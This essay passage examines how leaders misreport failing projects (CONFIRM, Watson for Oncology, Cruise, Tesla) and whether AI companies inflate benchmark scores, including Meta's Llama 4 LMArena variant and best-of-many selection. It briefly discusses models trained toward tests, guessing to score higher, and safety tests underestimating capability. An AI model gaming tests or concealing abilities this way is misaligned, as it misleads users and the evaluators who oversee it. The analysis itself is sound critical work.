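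The retiring chiefs made no unusual provisions in their last quarter, even though they knew a successor was coming, whereas the Argentine loan officers admitted problems with their loans before the handover. Sarkar's team infers that the chiefs understood their loans and saw no need for extra caution. Another explanation is that a successor's findings threaten only someone who will still be at the bank to face the consequences. The chiefs were retiring, while all but one of the loan officers stayed at the bank until the records ended. The study can't separate self-justification from career concerns, or either of them from the newcomers' caution.

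Evidence from outside banking is broader but harder to interpret. Chulkov and Barron (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures*, studied 3,061 American companies and almost 3,600 chief executive departures. They began with a model of reputation in which a chief executive learns before anyone else that an investment has failed. If he continues it, he hides his mistake only until the results come out, so he can protect more of his reputation by leaving before then.

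The model implies that chiefs should leave before bad results appear, and the researchers found this pattern for unplanned departures, which include resignations, dismissals and retirements before 60. In the year of such a departure, a company's return on its assets, compared with its industry, was about 4.3 percentage points lower than expected from its own record. The company was also more likely to begin reporting discontinued operations, which are parts of the business it was selling or closing. It published these figures after the chief had gone. Planned successions, and departures because of illness or death, had no clear effect.

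But a board can see how a year is going long before the public does. If it dismisses its chief executive in October because sales have collapsed, the bad results will also come out after he has left. Chulkov and Barron counted 198 dismissals, and some of the 370 resignations and 886 early retirements may have been dismissals too. They acknowledge other possible explanations, such as a market change that turned a good investment bad. Their evidence that executives leave with their reputations intact comes from a much smaller group, in which those who resigned and found another top job earned 86% more there.

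Departures through illness or death help test whether chief executives commonly hide failures, because these successors did not choose the company's old projects either. If there were hidden failures that a newcomer would expose at once, results should also get worse after these departures. The estimated fall is only 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so a fall as large as the one around unplanned departures is unlikely. Planned successions show a similarly small effect, with a much narrower margin of error. New chiefs may need more than one set of accounts to find the problems, and planned successors tend to change less. Still, these results give little reason to think that most chief executives leave large hidden failures behind.

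Successors seem to recognise bad news sooner in banks, where accounts depend on executives' estimates of losses that have not happened yet. The pattern holds less widely in other companies. Chulkov and Barron's explanation is a version of career concerns, but they don't test it against self-justification, and their data don't show that anyone concealed anything.

### How optimism can turn into deliberate misstatement

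A false report can begin without an intention to deceive. In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, Schrand and Zechman (2012) read the notices that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, issued against 49 companies for misstating their accounts. In 13 cases, the regulator described personal gain as the main motive and made at least one executive give up money. This group includes Enron, Tyco, Adelphia and HealthSouth (Schrand and Zechman, 2011). The other 36 companies had more ordinary aims. Of these, 26 wanted to meet a target, such as an internal budget or a Wall Street forecast, and six wanted a higher share price before raising money.

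Schrand and Zechman think that most of these 36 cases began with optimism. An executive makes a hopeful judgement, for instance that a sale is certain enough to count this year. He may fully believe it, or he may know that it is a little too optimistic and expect next year's business to cover the difference. When the next year's results are disappointing, he must either admit that the earlier figure was too high or knowingly misstate the accounts by more.

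The amount has to grow because sales counted early can't be counted again the next year. Suppose a company sells $100 million of goods every year, but reports $110 million by counting $10 million of next year's sales early. Next year it has only $90 million left to count, so it must borrow $20 million from the following year to report $110 million again. The year after that it needs $30 million. The amount grows even if the executive is only trying to keep reported sales level, and it grows faster if he has promised growth.

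This arithmetic applies to an AI company's revenue as it does to any other company's. It doesn't apply to test scores, because inflating this year's score takes nothing away from next year's. Public forecasts are somewhere in between, because a leader who has announced that an ability will arrive by a certain date must eventually deliver it, withdraw the forecast or find a looser definition that makes the forecast true.

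The records fit this account fairly well. The median misstatement among the 36 companies grew by 18% from the first year to the second and by 26% from the second to the third, although few cases lasted that long. Schrand and Zechman also compared the companies with others of similar size in the same industries. Excluding misstatements, income fell by 38% in the first year at the typical misreporting company and by 31% at the typical comparison company, which is not a significant difference. The misreporting companies had therefore reported more optimistic figures in similar conditions, rather than simply being unluckier.

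The 13 fraud cases were different. Underlying income fell by 143% in the first year, so the typical company went from profit to loss. The misstatements did not grow steadily after that, and they continued even when business improved. Executives in these cases seem more likely to have intended to deceive from the start than those in the other 36.

The evidence that the 36 companies had unusually overconfident leaders is weaker, and Schrand and Zechman themselves call it mixed. Less of the executives' pay depended on performance, which some economic models associate with mild overconfidence. This also gave them less to gain from cheating. Their companies were hiring while earnings fell, which suggests that the executives really expected a recovery. But they did not differ reliably from other executives in education or gender, which the researchers also used as rough signs of overconfidence.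 In a separate group of 92 hardware and software companies, those with more overconfident executives were more likely to face enforcement, but only eight of the 92 did, so that result depends on very few cases.

This study adds a third cause, sincere optimism, which can lead an executive to make the first misstatement even if he has no need to justify himself and no fear for his career. The later misstatements are more like escalation, because each one commits him to a larger one. He may continue because he can't accept that he was wrong, because he fears for his job, or because he hopes that one good year will make the problem disappear. The study does not separate these motives. A successor would inherit the same gap in the accounts but could blame the person who created it.

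The 49 cases are also weak evidence of how often optimism leads to misreporting, because the sample includes only companies that the regulator caught. An executive who counted a sale too early and then had an excellent year would never have appeared in it. The researchers also could not observe anyone's state of mind at the start, so they inferred the early optimism from the accounts and from the regulator's description of the motives. Some of the 36 cases may therefore have been deliberate from the first year.

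## What happened in earlier projects whose leaders had staked their names on them?

In four well-known projects, customers, partners or regulators heard a more favorable account than insiders could have given them. The projects were a travel reservation system, an AI system that recommended cancer treatments, and two attempts at self-driving cars. All four involved misleading statements, but escalation of commitment is hard to show in any of them because fear, poor communication or sincere optimism explains much of what happened.

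### CONFIRM

In 1988 AMR, the parent company of American Airlines, joined with Hilton, Marriott and the car-rental company Budget to build CONFIRM, a single computer system for booking hotel rooms and rental cars. Tech Monitor reported that CONFIRM would be compatible with SABRE, American's very successful airline reservation system, and would take about six months to develop. The six months may have covered only the design phase, because the plan set a completion date of June 1992 and a cost of $55 million. One stated aim was a system "superior to any current reservation system".

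The fullest history is Effy Oz's 1994 article *When professional standards are lax*. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, drew a timeline from it for his engineering students at MIT. By February 1990 the project was three months late. That spring, employees estimated that they would miss the deadline, and their managers told them to change the dates to match the original calendar. By October the project was a year late. The following spring, managers told staff to make the timetable fit or be fired. In the summer of 1991 a consultant reviewed the project and wrote a very negative report. Managers buried the report and fired the consultant.

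AMR admitted some of the trouble. A new plan in February 1991 raised the projected cost to $92 million and delayed the full system to March 1993, although a partial version was still due in June 1992. In April 1992, AMR announced that technical problems would take another 18 months to fix. According to USA Today's *DECISIONLINE* (1992), AMR said the news had surprised even its top people. Eight managers lost their jobs after an internal audit found that information about the project's true state had not been passed on. Hilton and Budget pulled out in June, and AMR cancelled the project in July. Saltzer puts the cost at $125 million spent and $160 million in lost opportunities.

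We rarely get such direct evidence of fear. The loan officers in Argentina seem to have worked out for themselves that bad news would hurt them, whereas CONFIRM's managers told their staff that it would. The managers themselves may have feared for their jobs, or they may have believed that a team with a tight deadline would catch up.

Whether this was escalation depends on who knew the project was failing. Someone who keeps funding a project because of false progress reports isn't escalating, since he believes it is going reasonably well. If AMR's top people really were surprised in April 1992, most of their earlier spending was not escalation. The managers who saw the real estimates are more plausible examples. They kept the project going and hid evidence that it was failing, but wanting to keep their jobs would have given them the same reason to do so even if they had inherited the project.

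Events after the April announcement are more useful, because by then everyone had the same bad news. Hilton and Budget left within about two months. AMR, which had led the project, still had 400 people working on it at the end of June and said it remained committed. Escalation theory predicts that the leader will hold on longest. But AMR was also considering whether to reimburse its partners, so it had more to gain than they did from finishing, though it still gave up a few weeks later.

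The sources call for some caution because Oz's references include Marriott's lawsuit against AMR, which presents one side, and trade press coverage of the dispute. AMR also sued, claiming that its partners had tried to twist CONFIRM to their own benefit and had made integration impossible by supplying only data specific to their own companies (Los Angeles Times, *AMR Sues Network Partners*, 1992). This could explain why the project was late, but not why staff had to change their dates. USA Today had also reported the audit three months before the lawsuits.

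Honest reports would probably not have saved CONFIRM, which Saltzer thinks was probably doomed from the start. He points out that the developers had chosen an IBM system that forced them to write in machine language, the most laborious way to program. The hotel chain Hyatt used more modern tools to build its own reservation system for $15 million and had a prototype working in three months. If Saltzer is right, the original mistake was technical, and the false reports delayed its discovery and made it more expensive.

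### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson system beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then applied it to medicine, and Ginni Rometty, the chief executive, called health care the company's "moonshot". One resulting product, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), IBM said that the product covered 13 cancers, that 230 hospitals used it and that its recommendations drew on data from real patients. IBM also claimed that Watson had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, a figure Best Practice AI quotes from press coverage.

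In June and July 2017 the deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division presented slides inside the company that reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The examples came from IBM's medical specialists and from customers. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the slides attributed the errors to Watson's training. IBM's engineers and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients' records, and on a few specialists' opinions instead of official guidelines.

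Doctors outside IBM heard a more favorable account that summer from researchers who presented studies in which Watson did well at the 2017 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to Cancer Health, the results astounded people in the field. Both accounts could be accurate, because studies of Watson often measured how frequently it agreed with a hospital's own doctors, and a system can agree with doctors most of the time and still be dangerous when it doesn't. For example, if it agreed in 90% of cases and one in ten of the disagreements was unsafe, 1% of its recommendations would be unsafe, or 840 among 84,000 patients. A doctor still has to approve each treatment, and Morris (2018) notes in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients were harmed.

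The public learned about the slides a year later, when someone gave them to the medical news site STAT. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* summarises STAT's finding that IBM promoted the product to hospitals around the world while its own specialists were finding these faults. IBM replied that it had kept improving Watson in response to feedback.

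Bad news about CONFIRM didn't reach the top of the company, whereas a senior medical executive at IBM wrote down the bad news about Watson and presented it to colleagues, but it didn't reach customers. Most of what IBM left out looks like selective reporting, since the numbers of hospitals and cancers could be true whatever the quality of Watson's advice. The claim about real patients is more serious, because the internal slides contradicted it. A more innocent reading is that specialists based the hypothetical cases on patients they had treated and IBM's marketing staff didn't appreciate the difference. We don't know who approved the wording or whether they had seen the slides.

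This is weak evidence of escalation. IBM kept selling a product after its own staff had found serious faults in it, but it might have done so because it hoped to fix the faults quietly or simply wanted the sales. The evidence would be stronger if executives who had championed Watson judged the slides more leniently than colleagues who had not, but no such comparison is public. It is also unclear how much Watson for Oncology alone cost. IBM spent roughly $4 billion buying companies for Watson Health, and in 2022 it sold much of that business to an investment firm, reportedly for about $1 billion.

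### Cruise

General Motors owned 80% of Cruise, a robotaxi company in San Francisco. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, had said that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. According to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024), Cruise was part of her plan to turn GM from "a 20th-century metal bender" into a transport company of the future.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath, seriously injuring her. Fortune (2024) reported that the car's software had misclassified the crash as a side collision and was pulling the car over.

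By the day after the collision, Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. It played the video, or tried to, in meetings with regulators and other officials, but the internet connection failed in three of them. Cruise's staff did not tell the officials about the dragging. With the press and the public, Cruise emphasised that another driver had caused the crash and did not mention the dragging. It kept giving out incomplete facts and footage after it had the full video, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

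California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon halted its fleet nationwide. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and other senior figures left, and the company cut 24% of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. After three months the firm concluded that Cruise's leaders and employees had not set out to deceive regulators, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Staff had expected the video to "speak for itself", which the firm judged fell short of concealment,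 according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Carscoops adds that Cruise failed to gather information from key witnesses and disbanded its response team soon after the crash.

Cruise's dispute with California's utilities regulator could have cost the company $1.5 million, and Fortune (2024) reported that it had offered $75,000. They settled in June 2024 for $112,500. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal road-safety agency $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. Two months later it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution.

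The false report matters because the frozen video can't excuse it. Someone who thinks the regulators have watched the footage may not describe it aloud, but a written report that omits the dragging is incomplete whether or not the video played properly. The law firm was also working for Cruise. Even so, the two accounts are compatible to some extent, since a company can admit that it filed a false report even if some of the employees who contributed to it didn't mean to deceive.

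The best clue to the motive is in Luu's summary of the law firm's findings, where Luu notes that Cruise's leaders were "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that their car had caused the accident. They were right that it hadn't. But people busy defending themselves against a false accusation can easily treat a true and damaging fact as a distraction. This resembles self-justification, although the leaders also had a practical reason to play down the dragging, since regulators could take away their permits.

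Escalation in the strict sense doesn't explain the misleading statements, which began within a day, before anyone had decided whether to put more money into Cruise. GM kept funding Cruise for another 14 months, which could be escalation or a reasonable attempt to rescue a valuable business. Barra then closed the robotaxi project she had promoted for years, so public commitment didn't prevent de-escalation in this case.

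### Tesla's self-driving promises

Tesla's case is different because the promises were public, had dates and came mostly from its chief executive, Elon Musk. The table lists some of the main ones.

| When | What Musk or Tesla promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | New Teslas have all the hardware they need to drive themselves, and one will cross the United States on its own by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date and brought out a stronger computer in 2019 |
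| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | The first paying passengers rode in June 2025, with a Tesla employee in the car |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Service in six metropolitan areas by October 2026, mostly in small zones |
| October 2026 | Customers' own cars drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

The latest promise is also narrower than the original. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that owners would add their cars to Tesla's own taxi fleet, so the cars would drive themselves only where that fleet already operates. The fleet mostly keeps to slow roads and avoids motorways, and every car in the San Francisco Bay Area still has a safety driver.

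People inside Tesla knew from the beginning that its self-driving system could do less than the company suggested publicly. In 2016 Tesla published a video of a car that seemed to drive itself. Ashok Elluswamy, an engineer who now leads Tesla's AI work, testified in a 2022 deposition that the car had followed a route mapped in advance and that the video was meant to show what could be built, not what customers could already use. In January 2021 Musk said he was highly confident that the car would drive itself more reliably than a person that year. In March a Tesla engineering director told California's motor-vehicle department that a claim of Musk's did not match "engineering reality" and that the system still needed a human driver, according to the department's notes of the call. The regulator therefore got a more accurate account than the public, which learned of the call only because a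 campaigning website obtained the notes through a public-records request.

News about the older computer came out more slowly. Tesla put the 2019 version, Hardware 3, in about 4 million cars. Musk conceded in April 2026 that these cars would never drive unsupervised. In October the company skipped a question about upgrades that was among the five most popular with shareholders (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). On 3 December Musk told the annual meeting that the chip had a hardware fault. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), Tesla had designed its next computer to move data to and from memory about three times as fast as Hardware 3, but it is actually about eight times as fast. On Tesla's published figures, this means the older chip manages about 28 gigabytes a second instead of 68. Musk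 blamed a component from another company, which he didn't name.

Tesla had previously said that self-driving simply needed more computing power than it had expected. Musk didn't say when Tesla's engineers found the fault, so it is unclear whether that explanation was an honest mistake. It was if they found the fault in 2026, but if they found it in 2020, Tesla kept selling the promise of self-driving for years after it had reason to doubt that the cars would be capable of it.

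Courts and regulators have reached different conclusions about parts of this record. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over Musk's self-driving claims, partly because US securities law gives forecasts some protection. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which the car was using Autopilot, a simpler driver-assistance system. In December 2025 California's motor-vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers. The department threatened to suspend Tesla's sales in the state, then dropped the threat in February 2026 after the company changed its marketing. None of these decisions establishes that Musk disbelieved his own forecasts.

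Eight independent forecasts, each as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, would all be too optimistic only about once in 256 times. But Musk's forecasts were not independent, since one mistaken belief, for example that cameras and more data would soon be enough, could have made them all too optimistic. Sincere optimism explains less well why the promised date often stayed about a year away, because someone who has missed several one-year deadlines should start to allow more time.

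Self-justification could keep a leader from learning this, but so could money. Tesla charged customers as much as $15,000 in advance for self-driving, which is easier to sell if it is promised for next year than for ten years away. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives*, notes that Musk's pay package depends partly on subscriptions to the software. Tesla also has a strong financial reason not to give up on older cars, whose owners could then demand refunds or new computers. Of the four histories, this one looks most like escalation, since the same leader has put more and more into the same promise for ten years, but it is also the one in which the leader's financial interests are easiest to see.

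The project may yet succeed. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the cars in Austin seemed to be running without supervisors. Tesla's taxis had driven a million miles unsupervised by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and nearly two million by 21 October. In late August, *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week* (Lambert, 2026) had put the fleet at about two dozen cars. Two dozen cars would each have to drive almost 900 miles a day to add a million miles in seven weeks, so the fleet has probably grown a lot since. Tesla is also starting to sell the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel. But staff still have to move stuck cars remotely, according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics, 2026).

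Musk's self-driving forecasts for 2017 and 2020 were wrong, and will remain so even if customers' cars do drive themselves in a few years. If that happens, many people will remember him as having been right too early.

### The projects that worked

People remember stubbornness differently when it succeeds, as with SABRE, the system that CONFIRM was supposed to build on. In 1953 C. R. Smith, president of American Airlines, happened to sit next to an IBM salesman on a flight, and their conversation led to the first online reservation system. IBM's *Sabre* describes it as a revolution in air travel. The people behind it predicted an improvement as dramatic as the jet airplane, and Airways calls the prediction "remarkably accurate".

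Max Hopper, who joined American in 1972 to move SABRE to a new computer centre in Tulsa, gave a less tidy account in an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2012). Smith and IBM first decided that the technology of the early and mid-1950s wasn't good enough and waited until the end of the decade. Some people at American still disagreed with the project, but Smith "made it happen". The argument was still going on when Hopper arrived. The marketing executive in charge of testing did not believe in central computers at all. Before their first meeting, he put a life ring on Hopper's chair as a warning that Hopper would need it by the time the executive had finished with him.

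Hopper wanted a test at full volume before the move, but staff would have had to re-enter a day's bookings on the new machines, and the airline refused to pay the overtime. The system therefore first ran at full volume on the day it went live. The team switched over at about nine in the morning, and by mid-afternoon the system was slowing down and losing records. At about six they gave up and went back to the old computers. They found the faults within two or three days and switched over successfully about six weeks later.

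With SABRE, a powerful chief executive overruled the doubters, his managers skipped a test to save money, and the system lost customers' bookings on its first day. These facts would fit a familiar story of failure, but because SABRE succeeded, they are usually told as a story about vision. Hopper later became AMR's most senior technology executive and held that position when CONFIRM collapsed. SABRE's success presumably contributed to AMR's confidence in CONFIRM. Saltzer sees CONFIRM as an example of the "second-system effect", in which people who have built one good system try to put everything into the next.

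The two projects differed in how easily problems could be hidden. Nobody could have kept the lost bookings of 1972 quiet for long, because reservation agents needed them the next morning. A slipping schedule is much easier to hide, since nobody outside the team can see that a half-written program is a year late. This could explain why the two projects' problems came out so differently, even if their leaders were equally committed. But Hopper was describing his own success 35 years later, so he may have made it sound smoother than it was.

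We hear about misreporting mainly when a project fails and its leader is well known. Suppose there are 200 large projects, and the leaders of 100 of them have publicly staked their names on success. In each group of 100, managers hide bad news in 20 projects, and half of those 20 fail. Commitment makes no difference in this example. Now suppose journalists and courts uncover nine of the ten cover-ups in the failed projects with committed leaders, because those leaders are well known, but only three of the ten in the other failed projects. Of the 12 known cover-ups, nine (75%) will involve a committed leader, and it will look as though commitment causes them. The 20 cover-ups in projects that succeeded will not be counted.

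Even among failed projects, the ones we can study are unusual, because similar projects that ended quietly would have left much less to read. Saltzer told his students that detailed accounts of disasters are rare because companies prefer to talk about winning ideas, lawyers may still be arguing over who is to blame, and the people involved fear for their careers or have moved on. We know about CONFIRM partly because the partners sued each other, about Watson because someone leaked slides, and about Cruise because a woman was badly hurt.

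In a fairer test, researchers would choose projects at launch, before anyone knew how they would end. They would record how publicly each leader was committed, then compare what each company said after a year or two with what its staff knew at the time. They would have to include projects that succeeded and leaders who had taken over someone else's plan. The Argentine bank's records allowed something close to this for loans, because the bank kept every rating whether or not the borrower later defaulted.

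## Do AI companies overstate what their models can do?

AI companies sometimes overstate what their models can do, usually by publishing scores that are accurate but come from flattering comparisons. The clearest case is Meta's Llama 4, whose best-known score came from a different version than the one people could download. But when the research group Epoch AI looked for inflated scores across many models in 2025, the gap it found was equal to less than three months of progress and could have been due to chance.

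### How an accurate score can mislead

Companies support their claims mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan reviewed several launch announcements in July 2024 and concluded that specific claims about scores are almost always correct, but found problems with what the companies compared.

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for the first GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI had since released a better version, GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks that researchers had run on both. Anthropic may not have realised this, because a Microsoft team had published the newer scores under the name GPT-4. Chan had to read the team's source code to find out which version it had used. Chan had also used the models and thought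 Opus was slightly better, so Anthropic's conclusion was probably right even though its comparison was unfair.

Two months later OpenAI announced GPT-4o with a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The chart compared this score, which GPT-4o achieved by reasoning step by step before answering, with scores that other models achieved without doing so. Under the same conditions as the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. The caption gave GPT-4o's method but did not mention that the other models had not used it. OpenAI's post also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Opus, and Chan suspected that GPT-4o did worse on the other four.

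A company can also train a model towards a benchmark, which changes the model as well as the report. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. Developers now do much of their training by rewarding a model when it succeeds at such tasks, so the training tasks increasingly resemble the tests. Test questions also leak into training data. This can happen without anyone meaning to cheat, but the model may still end up less useful than its score suggests. For example, a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer will do better on a multiple-choice medical exam than one that admits it doesn't know, but it will be worse at helping a doctor.

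Benchmarks can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) may fail because it can't get past a website's check for human users, or because the testers can't afford to run it for long enough. Safety tests can similarly underestimate a model if testers don't do enough to bring out its abilities, a problem known as weak elicitation.

### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, the smaller Scout and the mid-sized Maverick. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings much like those in chess. If one model is rated 100 points above another, voters are expected to prefer it about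 64% of the time.

The score put Maverick second on LMArena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers then noticed that Meta had tuned this version for conversation and that it differed from the one people could download, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). LMArena soon added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

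Meta had disclosed the experimental version only briefly, but it had not broken LMArena's rules. A spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". LMArena replied that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions. He said that users were seeing uneven quality because of software that still needed fixing.

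As he was leaving Meta, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. If he is right, the problem extends well beyond LMArena. But LeCun said he had had almost no involvement with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He also considers language models a dead end and was starting a company based on a rival approach.

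LeCun's account also suggests that Meta's staff may have misled Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. LeCun said Zuckerberg "was really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. If Zuckerberg was upset about the scores themselves, and not just the bad publicity, then the leader who had staked the company on AI had been misled too. The Verge mentions a report that Meta had repeatedly delayed the launch because the model fell short of its own expectations. A team with a disappointing model and an impatient boss has career reasons to exaggerate its results, as CONFIRM's managers did.

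The 1417 figure appeared in Meta's launch post. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey with a title similar to the post's, classifies the figure as a marketing claim and advises readers to keep such claims separate from the benchmark tables in the model card.

### What a company gains by testing many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model versions on LMArena in the month before the launch, or 43 counting the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 between January and March. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they decided not to release.

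The argument against this practice is statistical. A version's score depends partly on how good it is and partly on luck, because it depends on which people happen to vote and what they ask. A company that picks the highest of many scores is therefore picking partly for luck. If *N* versions are equally good and their measured scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, then the expected value of the highest score is greater than the expected value of any single one:

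E[max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)] > E[*s*ₖ]

The gain from picking the best score depends on how much the scores vary. If they follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 is 1.54 above, and the best of 27 is about 2 above. If random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies of a model would on average score about 20 points too high.

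Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures. The summary of results reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the detailed account reports about 50 points from 20. By the arithmetic above, these gains would require the scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively. LMArena's organisers objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily. The organisers estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win about 51.6% of votes against an equally good model. They added that the gain disappears as new people vote.

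The researchers, many of whom worked at Cohere, a smaller AI developer, also ran a test on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is consistent with chance. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because chance alone moved a model several places, and a company that can hide the lower score will report the higher one.

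Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of this gap may also be luck. But if one version really is better at winning votes, new votes won't remove its advantage, and LMArena thinks it is good that companies can find their best version this way. That is reasonable if the company then releases the version that won, but Meta released a different one. About 20 points of luck could hardly explain a fall from second place to 32nd, so most of the fall probably came from the difference between the two models.

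Singh's team also tested how much a developer gains by training on LMArena's own conversations. Raising their share of the training data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks LMArena's rankings. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. If it does, the companies with the most LMArena data have an advantage. The researchers estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of that data.

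Both sides had something at stake, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and LMArena runs it. LMArena accepted part of the criticism. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

### Are scores inflated in general?

Llama 4 became famous because people caught Meta, so it can't show how common the problem is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for inflation across the industry. The paper came from Epoch AI, and it combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale using this formula:

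score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

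To look for inflation, the researchers split benchmarks into those on which at least one of eight developers had ever published a score and those on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard, which left nine reported benchmarks and ten unreported ones. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. If companies train towards the benchmarks they report, or choose to report those on which their models score well, models should look more capable on the reported group.

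They did, by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The researchers also divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how large a gap chance would produce. On average, about 22% of these splits gave a gap at least as large (p = 0.22), so the result was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that benchmark scores are not mostly hype, but it doesn't show that companies report their scores fairly. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could miss a fairly large effect. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the data are also compatible with a true gap of 0.3 units, or more than six months of progress.

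The test measures only the difference between the two groups. If developers train on tasks that resemble benchmarks in general, as Kapoor and colleagues describe, scores could rise on both groups and the gap would stay small. The definition of a reported benchmark is also loose. If Meta published a score on a benchmark once, that counts as a reason for every other company to train for it. Averaging over all models could also hide large score inflation by one company.

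The study could not have detected Meta's trick with Llama 4, because LMArena was not among its 38 benchmarks. Some of the data came from tests that Epoch AI ran. Those scores can show whether a company trained its model towards a test, but not whether its announcement used outdated scores for rivals or tested its own model under better conditions. Google DeepMind, whose models were among those tested, funded the study, and two of its employees were co-authors.

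The data do show that companies' models have different strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. A company that mainly reports the tests its models are good at will make them look better overall than they are, even if it built those strengths for its customers and not for the benchmarks.

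### Claude Mythos Preview

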